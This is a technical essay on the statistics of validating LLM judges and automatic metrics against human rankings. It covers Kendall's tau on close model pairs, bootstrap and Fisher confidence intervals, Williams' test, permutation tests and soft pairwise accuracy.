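Chatbot Arena ranks models of very different quality, and agreement with its ranking depends heavily on which models a study uses. Perlitz and colleagues compared the Arena with AlpacaEval and two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They computed tau for the top 15, top 10 and top 5 models. Whether two benchmarks agreed depended on the cutoff, and benchmarks that agreed well over a wide range of models often agreed poorly on the best few.

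A smaller set could lower agreement by chance, so the researchers also compared sets of the same size. They drew one set at random from the whole ranking and took the other from neighbouring ranks, such as third to seventh. Agreement was lower for the neighbouring models, especially in small sets.

This is partly because tau is calculated from pairs of models. Every pair is equally likely to appear in a random draw, so the average tau over many draws equals the tau for the whole set, whatever the size of the draw. Smaller random draws give more variable results. Sets of neighbouring models contain only close pairs, which lower the average.

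Model strength alone doesn't explain the pattern here either. Agreement was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, about 0.3 among the strongest and below 0.2 in the middle. The weakest models' scores were also the most spread out. Perlitz and colleagues caution that low agreement may simply mean that one of the benchmarks can't rank similar models consistently. If a small change in either benchmark's questions would reorder the top three models, the two benchmarks won't agree on their order.

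Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear example in *Lost in Benchmarks?* of how weak models can raise the measured agreement. They tested 12 models, deliberately including four weak ones, on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions in total. They then compared the benchmark ranking with one based on two public arenas where people vote. Tau between the two rankings was 0.644 with the weak models and 0.238 without them.

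These values fit rankings of ten and seven models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.644 means that 8 are discordant. Seven models form 21 pairs, and a tau of 0.238 also means that 8 are discordant. All the discordant pairs were therefore among the seven strong models, and the 24 pairs that included at least one of the three weak models were all ordered correctly. A random ranking of seven models would do at least as well as 0.238 about 28% of the time.

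The researchers also looked for questions that distinguish models better. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which models the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models near that difficulty. The chance of a correct guess is c, and d is the highest probability of success even for a very able model. A question that every strong model answers correctly gives almost no information about how those models rank. The researchers selected the 1,000 questions that were most informative about the models' abilities.

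| Questions | τ with weak models | Discordant pairs of 45 | τ without weak models | Discordant pairs of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.644 | 8 | 0.238 | 8 |
| 1,000 most informative | 0.689 | 7 | 0.905 | 1 |

The selected questions put the strong models in almost the same order as the human ranking did. But six errors now involved weak models, compared with none before. The tau for all ten models rose by only 0.045 and did not reveal either change. The selection used answers from the same 12 models, so the improvement might be smaller on new models.

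### LLM judges and small improvements

Most of the questions in that experiment have fixed answers. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether benchmarks of open-ended answers, most of them graded by LLM judges, can separate models of similar ability. They used Deutsch and colleagues' method, with Chatbot Arena as the human reference. For each benchmark, they compared tau on all pairs of models with tau on pairs that differed by less than the typical gain reported in recent papers.

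| Benchmark | τ, all pairs | Typical reported gain, in points | τ, pairs closer than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 2 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 2 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 2 | 0.38 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A tau of 0.20 means that about 60% of the pairs are in the right order. A developer who reports a two-point gain on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval therefore has only weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. Including all pairs up to 10 points apart raised tau to 0.73.

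Part of the problem may come from how some of these benchmarks compute scores. AlpacaEval's judge compares each model's answers with those of a single reference model, and the score is how often the tested model wins. If the reference is far stronger than two tested models, both lose almost every comparison and get nearly the same score, even if one is clearly better.

Xu and colleagues found that the choice of reference model affects rankings even when people do the judging. They took votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked models by their results against one reference at a time. The tau between these rankings and the full Arena ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reference. The GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses by default gave the lowest value, although it was the best reference for ranking other top models.

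WildBench, another LLM-judged benchmark, combines results against three reference models. Its tau was 0.90 on all pairs of 21 models and 0.455 on pairs less than two points apart, while each reference alone had a tau of zero or below on those close pairs. In the published scores, only 11 of the 210 pairs were this close. WildBench ordered eight of them correctly, and one more error would have lowered tau to 0.27. Using three references also requires three times as many comparisons as using one. When Xu and colleagues spread a fixed number of comparisons over several references on AlpacaEval, they found no consistent benefit.

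Uncertainty in the human ranking could explain some of these low values. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* by using only pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals in the Arena did not overlap. They compared 18 models and chose close pairs by human rating instead of the grader's score.

Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge and set-up. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's questions, tau dropped by about 0.25 for models up to roughly 40 Arena points apart. A 40-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Noise in the human ranking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though there were again few close pairs.

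### Which spread is the right one?

A validation is most informative when its systems differ by about as much as the systems the grader will later compare. A research group using a grader to choose between two versions of the same model needs evidence from pairs of systems that are similarly close. A company removing clearly unsuitable models from a long list can rely on a validation that covers a wider range of systems.

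The reason is that overall pairwise accuracy is an average over gaps of different sizes:

Overall accuracy = Σ (share of pairs with a given gap × accuracy at that gap)

The share of pairs that a grader orders correctly depends on which systems the study includes. In the numerical illustration, the grader orders 97% of pairs correctly when the systems are widely spread. A team comparing versions 2 points apart should expect it to order 61% correctly, and a team rejecting systems at least 20 points worse than the best should expect nearly 100%. Reporting accuracy for each size of gap between systems is more useful than reporting a single average, because readers can apply it to a different mix of systems. Deutsch and colleagues similarly recommend reporting correlations for several sizes of difference, and Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring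 models.

The measured agreement also depends on whether close pairs are chosen by the grader's scores or by human scores. A developer who has only the grader's scores and sees a two-point gain needs evidence from pairs that the grader scored two points apart. Someone who wants to know whether a grader can detect small real improvements needs pairs that are close in the human scores. The two sets can differ considerably. For example, if a grader gives nearly equal scores to a good system and a poor one, the pair is close in the grader's scores but not in the human scores.

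Evaluators face a similar decision about outliers. A broken system is a reasonable test for a grader that has to catch failures during development, but it provides little evidence about whether the same grader can choose between the two best candidates. Reports can cover both uses by giving agreement with and without the outlier.

Validating a grader on close pairs is harder when few systems are available. Ranking five systems gives only four pairs of neighbours, and people may not be able to tell confidently which system in each pair is better. Deutsch and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare similar systems' outputs directly, instead of scoring a varied set of systems one by one. This focuses human effort on the pairs whose order is most in doubt.

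## How wide the uncertainty is: bootstrapping systems and test items

A grader's tau on sixteen systems is an estimate. Sixteen other systems, or the same sixteen on other articles, would have given a different value, and tau alone doesn't show how different. Researchers often estimate the margin of error with the bootstrap, which treats the data they have as a stand-in for all the data they might have collected.

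Bootstrapping is simple for a single list of results. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, an accuracy of 75%. An analyst draws 200 questions at random from those 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some questions come up several times and others never do. Accuracy on this redraw might be 73% or 78%. After thousands of redraws, the range spanned by the middle 95% of the accuracies is a 95% confidence interval.

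### Redrawing a two-way table

It is less obvious what to redraw when a validation's data form a table of systems and test items. Redrawing single outputs would be a mistake. If 16 systems each summarize 100 articles, the 1,600 summaries are not independent observations, because all the summaries from one system share its strengths and weaknesses. *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyzes this problem for a simple average. By its analysis, treating all 1,600 summaries as independent would understate the part of the variance that comes from differences between systems by a factor of about 100, the number of summaries per system.

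In their 2021 paper on resampling, Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to redraw whole rows or columns instead. The fullest version works as follows:

1. Draw N systems at random, with replacement, from the N systems in the study.
2. Draw M test items from the M items in the same way.
3. Fill two new N-by-M tables with the grader's scores and the human scores for the drawn systems on the drawn items.
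4. Compute the agreement between the new tables and record it.
5. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded values as the ends of the interval.

The other two versions skip either step 1 or step 2. Each version gives an interval for a different situation:

| Redrawn | Held fixed | The interval describes agreement on |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Systems | The same systems, with other items of the same kind |
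| Systems | Test items | Other systems of the same kind, with the same items |
| Both | Neither | Other systems and other items of the same kind |

In the hypothetical study with five systems and three test items, the grader swapped systems B and C, for a tau of 0.8. Suppose we redraw the systems and get A, B, B, C and E. The two copies of B tie in both rankings, so tau-b leaves that pair out. Two of the other nine pairs are now discordant, because C is paired with each copy of B, and tau-b falls to 5/9, or 0.56. If we keep the original systems and redraw the items as 1, 1 and 2, the grader puts B and C in the right order but ties A with B, and tau-b rises to 0.95. Using both the redrawn systems and the redrawn items gives 0.88.

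Five systems can be redrawn in 3,125 equally likely ways, few enough to check them all. About 58% of the redraws leave out B or C, the only pair the grader got wrong, so their tau is 1. About 1% contain only B and C, so their tau is −1. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. Redrawing only the three test items gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.95.

### Testing the intervals on held-out systems

Developers usually apply a grader to systems and test items that were not used to validate it. Deutsch and colleagues therefore tested how well each kind of interval carried over to new data. They randomly split a dataset's systems and items into two halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times for each of three summarization datasets. The grader was QAEval, which uses question answering to check a summary's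 content, and they measured agreement with Pearson's r.

The table shows how often the interval contained the other half's system-level correlation. The last row uses the Fisher interval, which comes from a formula instead of redraws.

| Method | TAC'08 (58 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw items | 58% | 68% | 70% |
| Redraw systems | 76% | 80% | 81% |
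| Redraw both | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Fisher formula | 72% | 85% | 87% |

The researchers expected a good interval to succeed 95% of the time, and they recommend redrawing both the systems and the test items because that method came closest. Redrawing only the items gave low success rates, so they also infer that more of the uncertainty comes from the systems than from the items.

However, 95% is too high a target for this test. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the other half's correlation is itself an estimate with its own error. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, explains the difference for averages. If two samples have the same size, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single average. An interval that extends k standard errors to each side of an estimate therefore has these chances of success:

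P(contains the true value) = 2Φ(k) − 1

P(contains an equal-sized repeat) = 2Φ(k/√2) − 1

For a 95% interval, k is 1.96, and the second probability is only 83.4%. In an internet study by Cumming and two colleagues, most of the published researchers who responded seemed to believe it was about 95%.

With these two formulas, the rates in the simulation can be converted into the approximate chance that each interval contains the true correlation:

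| Method | Contained the other half's correlation | Implied chance of containing the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw items | 58–70% | 75–86% |
| Redraw systems | 76–81% | 90–94% |
| Redraw both | 82–98% | 94–99.9% |
| Fisher formula | 72–87% | 87–97% |

On this reading, redrawing only the items still gives intervals that are much too narrow. Redrawing only the systems does better than it first appeared, giving intervals that are only slightly too narrow. Redrawing both gives intervals that are about right on TAC'08 and too wide on the two smaller datasets. Its high rates on those two datasets are still useful to someone who wants to predict the correlation in another study of the same size, because the simulation measured that.

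The conversion is rough because it assumes that estimates follow a normal curve, and correlations based on eight systems, half of those in SummEval, are often skewed. The 1,000 splits also reuse the same systems, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 separate studies would.

Owen's analysis offers a possible reason for the caution. Let S, I and E be the variances that come from systems, from items and from quirks of single outputs. The variance of the average over a complete table is

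S/N + I/M + E/(NM)

Redrawing both rows and columns gives a variance estimate that is too large by about 2(S + I + E)/(NM), so it includes the variation specific to single outputs three times. The excess is small if differences between systems dominate and larger if single outputs vary a lot. Owen also cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such a table. These results concern averages, so they only suggest what happens to a correlation.

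### The interval for ROUGE-2

Deutsch and colleagues then redrew both systems and items to compute intervals for about a dozen summarization graders, this time using Kendall's tau. The intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, the interval on SummEval's 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84. They calculated that ROUGE-2 therefore puts between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order, which ranges from excellent to slightly worse than chance.

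The researchers doubt that the true value is near either end, because most of the redraws gave values in between. The interval may also be too wide. In the simulation, the intervals for SummEval contained the other half's correlation 98% of the time, which implies that they were about 1.7 times as wide as necessary. If this interval were too wide by the same factor, the proper one would still span about 0.55 on the tau scale.

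On TAC'08, with 58 systems, the interval for ROUGE-2 was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74, or 13% to 26% of pairs in the wrong order. The number of systems accounts for only part of the difference. Margins of error typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, so going from 16 to 58 systems should roughly halve the width. The TAC'08 interval is about a quarter as wide. The datasets also differ in their articles, their human scores and how far apart the systems are.

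Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) later ran into the same problem with far more human annotation. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, they collected about 14,000 annotations of summaries, covering 500 texts in each of three test sets, but the sets had only 12, 8 and 8 systems. The confidence intervals for system-level agreement were still wide, although using more articles narrowed them.

### An interval from a formula

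Many papers publish a correlation without the scores behind it, so readers can't run a bootstrap. The Fisher interval needs only the correlation and the number of systems. It stretches the scale so that the margin of error is about the same everywhere, adds and subtracts that margin, and converts the ends back. For Kendall's tau, the 95% interval is

tanh( arctanh(τ) ± 1.96 × √(0.437/(N − 4)) )

Some of the LLM judges in Han and Kim's study reached a tau of 0.667. On the stretched scale, that tau becomes 0.805, and with nine systems the margin is 1.96 × √(0.437/5) = 0.579. The interval runs from 0.225 to 1.384, which converts back to a tau of 0.22 to 0.88. A tau of 0.667 means the judge put 6 of the 36 pairs, or 17%, in the wrong order, and the interval for that share runs from 6% to 39%.

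Deutsch and colleagues object that the formula assumes normally distributed scores. They tested this on the human scores and those of 13 graders in each of the three datasets. The systems' average scores departed significantly from a normal distribution in 11 of 14 cases on SummEval, 3 of 14 on TAC'08 and none on REALSumm. However, such tests often fail to detect departures when there are only 16 or 25 systems.

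The objection has less force for tau than for Pearson's r, which the simulation used. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, note that the version for tau also works if stretching or squeezing each scale, without changing the order of the scores, would make them jointly normal. Skewed scores alone are therefore not a problem, but a cluster of similar systems plus one outlier may still be.

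The small number of systems is a bigger concern. Bonett and Wright say the formula's variance is accurate only for tau below 0.8, and they cite simulations by Long and Cliff in which the interval worked reasonably well with more than about ten observations. Long and Cliff (1997), in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau*, tested samples of 10, 50 and 200 and got the best results from a different interval, which estimates the variance from the sample itself. Nine systems is just below the smallest sample they tested, and many validations of LLM judges have fewer.

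The formula also treats the systems as a random sample, which isn't always what a study needs. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked whether professional translators would rank nine translation systems differently if each document mixed sentences from several systems. They required the lower end of a bootstrap interval for the tau between the two rankings to be at least 0.667, and they resampled only the documents. That is reasonable for checking whether these nine systems would keep their order on other documents. To claim the same for other sets of nine systems, they would need a wider interval. By the Fisher formula, its lower end reaches 0.667 only if the observed tau is at least about 0.88, which allows at most two discordant pairs out of 36.

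### Where the bootstrap breaks down

Redrawing works when a study has enough systems to represent the variety of systems that could have been in it. With four systems, there are only 35 distinct redraws, ignoring order. All four systems appear in just 9% of random redraws. A third of random redraws contain only two different systems, so tau must be 1 or −1.

Bootstrapping a handful of systems can give absurd intervals. Suppose a grader ranks four systems correctly except for one swapped pair of neighbours, for a tau of 0.67. About 5% of redraws contain only the two swapped systems, each at least once, and return −1, while many others leave out one of the two and return 1. The 95% interval therefore runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. If the grader ranks all four systems correctly, every redraw returns 1, except those with four copies of one system, which have no tau and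 which analysts have to discard. The interval then runs from 1 to 1 and shows no uncertainty at all.

An interval of zero width doesn't mean that the grader is perfect. It means that the study contains no example of a mistake, and redrawing can't create one. The Mallows model from the section on chance gives a more realistic picture. It can be used to find the highest error rate at which a grader would still rank all the systems perfectly at least 5% of the time:

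| Systems, all ranked correctly | Interval for τ from redrawing systems | Highest share of wrong pairs not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% (random ranking) |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 to 1 | 12% |

Such perfect results do occur. Most of the graders that Kulkarni and colleagues tested on three models had a tau of 1.00, so redrawing the models would have shown no uncertainty about those graders. Liu and colleagues report a tau of 1.00 for ROUGE-2 on eight systems that summarized chat dialogues, but only 0.64 on eight systems that summarized news articles in a single sentence.

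Redrawing items as well as systems can give a grader with a tau of 1 an interval with some width. If two systems are close, some selections of items will reverse them in one ranking but not the other. The interval still doesn't account for kinds of systems the study left out, such as one whose style the grader overrates. The Fisher formula doesn't help either, because it divides by zero when there are four systems, and the stretched value is infinite when tau is 1.

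The same difficulty arises in economics. *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) applies the two-way bootstrap to data on flows between six industries. About 2% of redraws contained only two different industries, which made the calculation fail or nearly fail. Around 3% of the estimates of one quantity were more than ten standard errors from the original estimate. The paper proposes an alternative bootstrap, which gave narrower intervals and fewer extreme values. Such methods typically give every unit a random weight instead of dropping some units. This would make tau less erratic with few systems, but tau for a perfect ranking would still be 1 whatever the weights.

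### What RehearsalBench holds fixed

In RehearsalBench (November 2026), Siddiqui and Perera ranked 12 models twice, once using simulated call centres and once using real organizational changes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. This interval is informative, but it doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of models.

To get the interval, the researchers resampled the 33 real changes 2,000 times and recomputed the second ranking each time. They kept the same 12 models and state that they also held the simulated ranking fixed. The interval therefore shows how much the agreement might vary if the same models had forecast other real changes, but not how much it might vary with other models or other simulated call centres.

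The upper end of the interval equals the observed correlation of 0.92. The researchers explain that this is already close to the maximum, so redrawing can lower it much more than raise it. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had nearly equal scores, so a different selection of changes easily reorders them.

The Fisher formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty from having only 12 models. For Spearman's correlation, Bonett and Wright replace the term under the square root with (1 + ρ²/2)/(N − 3), which changes the interval to 0.67 to 0.98. Their simulations of this version started at 20 observations, so its accuracy for 12 is uncertain. Both intervals suggest that the rankings are genuinely related, but neither covers all sources of uncertainty, and one that did would probably extend lower.

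Siddiqui and Perera also removed one model at a time, and the correlation never fell below 0.90, so no single model is responsible for the agreement. But this is a much milder test than bootstrapping the models would have been, because it always keeps 11 of the 12 models, while a bootstrap sample of 12 contains fewer than eight different ones on average.

Redrawing the models one by one could understate the uncertainty. Ten of the 12 come from four developers, and models from the same developer may make similar forecasts. The researchers handled a similar problem among the real changes by redrawing randomized trials by study, which keeps related results together. They could redraw models by developer in the same way, but that would leave only six developers to draw from, too few for a dependable bootstrap.

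## Testing whether one grader is better than another

Nearly all the intervals that Deutsch and colleagues computed for summarization graders overlapped. The data could still show that one grader is better than another, because each interval describes a single grader's agreement with people, and comparing two graders depends on the difference in their agreement.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison

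Two graders validated on the same data share the systems, the test items and the human scores, so they also share much of the luck. If annotators happen to put two nearly equal systems in the wrong order, for example, the taus of both graders tend to fall. Shared luck cancels when one tau is subtracted from the other:

Var(τ₁ − τ₂) = Var(τ₁) + Var(τ₂) − 2 Cov(τ₁, τ₂)

Suppose two graders have taus of 0.7 and 0.5, each with a margin of error of 0.3. Their intervals, 0.4 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.8, overlap widely, but the difference of 0.2 may still be significant. That depends on the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, which can't be read from the separate intervals. If the correlation is 0.9, the margin for the difference is 0.3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or 0.13, and the difference is significant. If the correlation is 0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the difference is not significant.

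The same thing happens when researchers compare two systems instead of two graders. In *Autorubric* (2026), the intervals of two AI research assistants overlapped. A test on the differences between their scores for each of 65 questions gave a p-value of 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash.

### Williams' test

Williams' test compares two correlations that share a variable, in this case the human scores. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, proposed it for translation graders, and WMT adopted it in 2016. The test needs only the number of systems N and three Pearson correlations across systems: r₁ and r₂ between each grader and the humans, and r₁₂ between the two graders. With r̄ as the average of r₁ and r₂,

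t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (N − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / ( 2K(N − 1)/(N − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³ ) ]

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

The result is compared with a t distribution with N − 3 degrees of freedom, so a study of four systems has only one degree of freedom.

The same gap between two graders' correlations can be statistically significant when both correlations are high but not when they are lower. With 16 systems and a correlation of 0.9 between the two graders (r₁₂), correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 give t = 2.56 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Correlations of 0.65 and 0.55 give t = 1.07 and a p-value of about 0.15.

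Deutsch and colleagues found with real data that Williams' test gives far fewer significant differences between graders when their correlations with human scores are lower. The German–English graders at WMT 2019 had an average correlation of 0.9, and the test gave significant differences for 81 of the 231 pairs. When the researchers shifted all the correlations down to an average of 0.6, which is typical of summarization, only 3 significant differences remained.

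They conclude that the test has little power (a low chance of detecting a real difference) when correlations are low. Part of this loss is unavoidable for any test that treats the systems as a sample, because the standard error of a Pearson correlation, roughly (1 − r²)/√(N − 1), is more than three times as large at r = 0.6 as at r = 0.9. The test also assumes normally distributed scores, as the Fisher interval does.

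Low power makes a non-significant result hard to interpret. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a study of story generation, found no significant differences between the top three graders for each criterion and took this as a sign that they perform similarly. They may perform similarly, but a test with low power would often find no significant difference even between graders that differ considerably.

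### Shuffling the graders' scores

Permutation tests don't assume that scores are normally distributed. To compare two models' accuracy on a set of questions, an analyst can randomly swap their results on each question, repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If it rarely is, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real difference.

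Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to swap scores between two graders:

| Scheme | Scores that move together | Swap patterns for 4 systems and 100 items | Intended to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERM-SYSTEMS | All of a system's scores | 2⁴ = 16 | Other systems, same items |
| PERM-INPUTS | All scores on a test item | 2¹⁰⁰ | Same systems, other items |
| PERM-BOTH | None: each output separately | 2⁴⁰⁰ | Other systems and other items |

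PERM-BOTH works as follows:

1. Standardize each grader's scores, so that a grader with a wider scale doesn't dominate.
2. Compute the real difference δ between the two graders' agreement with the human scores.
3. For each output, flip a coin. On heads, swap the two graders' scores for that output.
4. Compute the difference in agreement between the two shuffled tables.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference larger than δ.

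Step 5 follows the published pseudocode, but it should also count shuffles whose result exactly equals δ. Such ties are rare with Pearson's r but common with tau when only a few systems are compared, and leaving them out can then make the p-value much too small.

To compare the power of different tests, Deutsch and colleagues needed two graders, one known to be worse. They used ROUGE-1, the word-counting formula, and made a worse version by calculating it from a random k% of each summary's words. They then counted how often each test identified the full ROUGE-1 as better in 1,000 trials on SummEval's 16 systems. PERM-BOTH had the highest power at every k. For system-level agreement, Williams' test and a bootstrap test that redrew both systems and articles almost never found a difference. The researchers therefore recommend PERM-BOTH.

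They then used it to compare about a dozen summarization graders by Pearson's r. At the system level, QAEval and BERTScore beat several others on TAC'08 and SummEval but did not differ significantly from each other. No other grader consistently outperformed every version of ROUGE.

The experiment measured only the tests' power, which is how often they detect a real difference between graders. It didn't measure how often they report a difference between equally good graders, so a test that always reported a difference would have scored perfectly.

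### The limit that few systems impose

PERM-SYSTEMS cannot produce very small p-values when there are few systems. The test either swaps each system's scores or leaves them as they are, so N systems give 2ᴺ patterns, one of which is the original data. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/2ᴺ.

| Systems | Swap patterns | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
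| 4 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With four systems, no difference between the graders can be significant at the 5% level, however large it is and however many test items the study has. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided minimum because swapping the two graders on every system reverses the difference without changing its size.

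In practice, p-values are often well above the minimum because many swap patterns tie with the original. For example, if two graders disagree only about the order of systems B and C, swapping the graders' scores for the other systems usually changes nothing.

PERM-INPUTS and PERM-BOTH have no such limit, because the number of patterns grows with the number of test items. PERM-BOTH can therefore find a significant difference between two graders on four systems, but it is less clear whether that result applies to other systems.

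### What happens to PERM-BOTH as test items multiply

Take four systems that people rank A, B, C, D. Grader X ranks them correctly, and grader Y reverses B and C. Their average scores over all test items are:

| System | Grader X | Grader Y | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Tau is 1 for X and 0.67 for Y, so δ is 0.33. We assume the two graders' scores have the same overall spread and typically differ by 2 points on a single output.

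PERM-BOTH gives each shuffled grader about half of X's scores and half of Y's for every system. Both shuffled averages for a system are therefore close to the midpoint, one slightly above it and the other equally far below. With M test items, the typical distance from the midpoint is

(typical difference on one output) / (2√M)

This is 0.32 points with 10 test items and 0.05 with 400. As items are added, the two shuffled graders become nearly identical, so the difference between their taus is almost always zero, while the real difference stays at 0.33.

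A shuffle matches the real difference only if one shuffled grader ranks B and C in the right order and the other ranks them in the wrong order. The midpoints of B and C are 0.4 apart, so the p-value is about 1 − Φ(0.4√M/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Test items | p, swapping each output (PERM-BOTH) | p, swapping whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
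| 50 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.000000008 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same averages and the same number of systems. The whole difference between the graders comes from one pair, B and C. With 400 items, PERM-BOTH makes it nearly certain that X orders that pair better than Y, but it adds no evidence about which grader would do better on four other systems.

Deutsch and colleagues expect PERM-BOTH results to generalize to other systems as well as other articles, because they think the test can be viewed as swapping systems and then swapping inputs. But doing this literally, with one coin flip for each system and one for each item, would also mix the two graders' scores about equally for every system. As items are added, each system's shuffled averages would still approach the midpoint between the two graders' averages.

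*Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) explains that a paired permutation test checks whether the scores are independent of the labels, which here are the names of the two graders. The test can reject the hypothesis of independence even when the graders are equally good overall, because one overrates some systems and the other overrates different ones.

The Mallows model used earlier for mediocre graders shows how often this could mislead. If two graders each get a quarter of pairs wrong on average, with independent mistakes, their taus on five systems differ about 83% of the time. With enough test items, nearly all of these differences would be significant in a two-sided PERM-BOTH test, although neither grader is better in general. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in 5% of such comparisons. Real graders tend to make similar mistakes,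 which would lower the 83%, but adding test items would not lower it.

This objection comes from working through the algorithm, not from a published critique, but some published results fit it. Liu and colleagues used a permutation test to compare 20 graders on the same 12 summarization systems, and found significant differences more often when they used more articles. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) used PERM-INPUTS to compare translation graders. PERM-INPUTS also gives smaller p-values with more items, but its results are only meant to apply to the same systems.

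The objection also suggests that some of PERM-BOTH's extra power in the power experiment may come from testing a claim that is easier to establish. The bootstrap test redraws whole systems, so it allows for the possibility that other systems would have favoured the other grader. PERM-BOTH mostly leaves this uncertainty out.

Adding artificial systems can reduce the problem. Graham and Liu proposed making them by mixing the translations of two competing systems, and *Investigating Data Variance in Evaluations of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) used 142 synthetic systems, which form about 10,000 pairs. Mixtures can make estimates steadier, but they can't show how a grader would treat a kind of system missing from the original set.

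### Soft pairwise accuracy

Researchers can also tell graders apart more easily by changing the measure of agreement. Pairwise accuracy is coarse because, with N systems, it can take only N(N − 1)/2 + 1 values, one for each possible number of correctly ordered pairs. That is 7 values for four systems and 92 for fourteen.

In practice, graders' accuracies fall in only part of the possible range. Thompson and colleagues looked at 21 graders that scored 14 English–German systems in 2022. The graders' accuracies ran from 0.626 to 0.813 and took only 11 distinct values, one of which was shared by five graders.

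Pairwise accuracy also ignores certainty. A grader gets full credit for a correct guess about two systems it can barely tell apart, and none if it reverses two systems that people consider nearly equal. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) instead compares p-values:

SPA = (1/P) × Σ (1 − |pʰ − pᵍ|)

The sum runs over all P pairs of systems. For each pair, pʰ is a one-sided p-value from the human scores, and pᵍ is the equivalent from the grader's scores. Values near 0 mean system i is clearly better than system j, values near 1 mean the reverse, and 0.5 means the scores favour neither. Both p-values come from a permutation test that randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each test item.

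| Human p | Grader p | Credit under SPA | Credit under pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |

An earlier measure for search engines served a similar purpose. In *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that between 22% and 37% of system pairs in 11 test collections did not differ significantly. Their version of Kendall's tau gives less credit for a correctly ordered pair if the difference is significant in only one of the two rankings.

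*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) reports that the organizers of a 2026 speech translation task use SPA, as WMT does. But Gao, Sicilia and Shi call SPA a heuristic in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), because a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better.

As test items are added, the p-value for any two systems that really differ moves towards 0 or 1, for both the grader and the humans. SPA then approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy, which can take only a few values when few systems are compared. SPA's finer scale therefore comes from uncertainty about the test items, not from having more systems.

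### Does finer separation mean more knowledge?

WMT sorts graders into significance clusters. The organizers start with the highest-scoring grader and move down the list, giving each one rank 1 until they reach a grader that differs significantly from one already ranked. That grader gets rank 2, and the process repeats from there.

The organizers warn that the clusters can be misleading. Suppose grader A is significantly better than C, but B is not significantly different from either. The procedure puts A and B in the first cluster and C in the second, even though the difference between B and C isn't significant.

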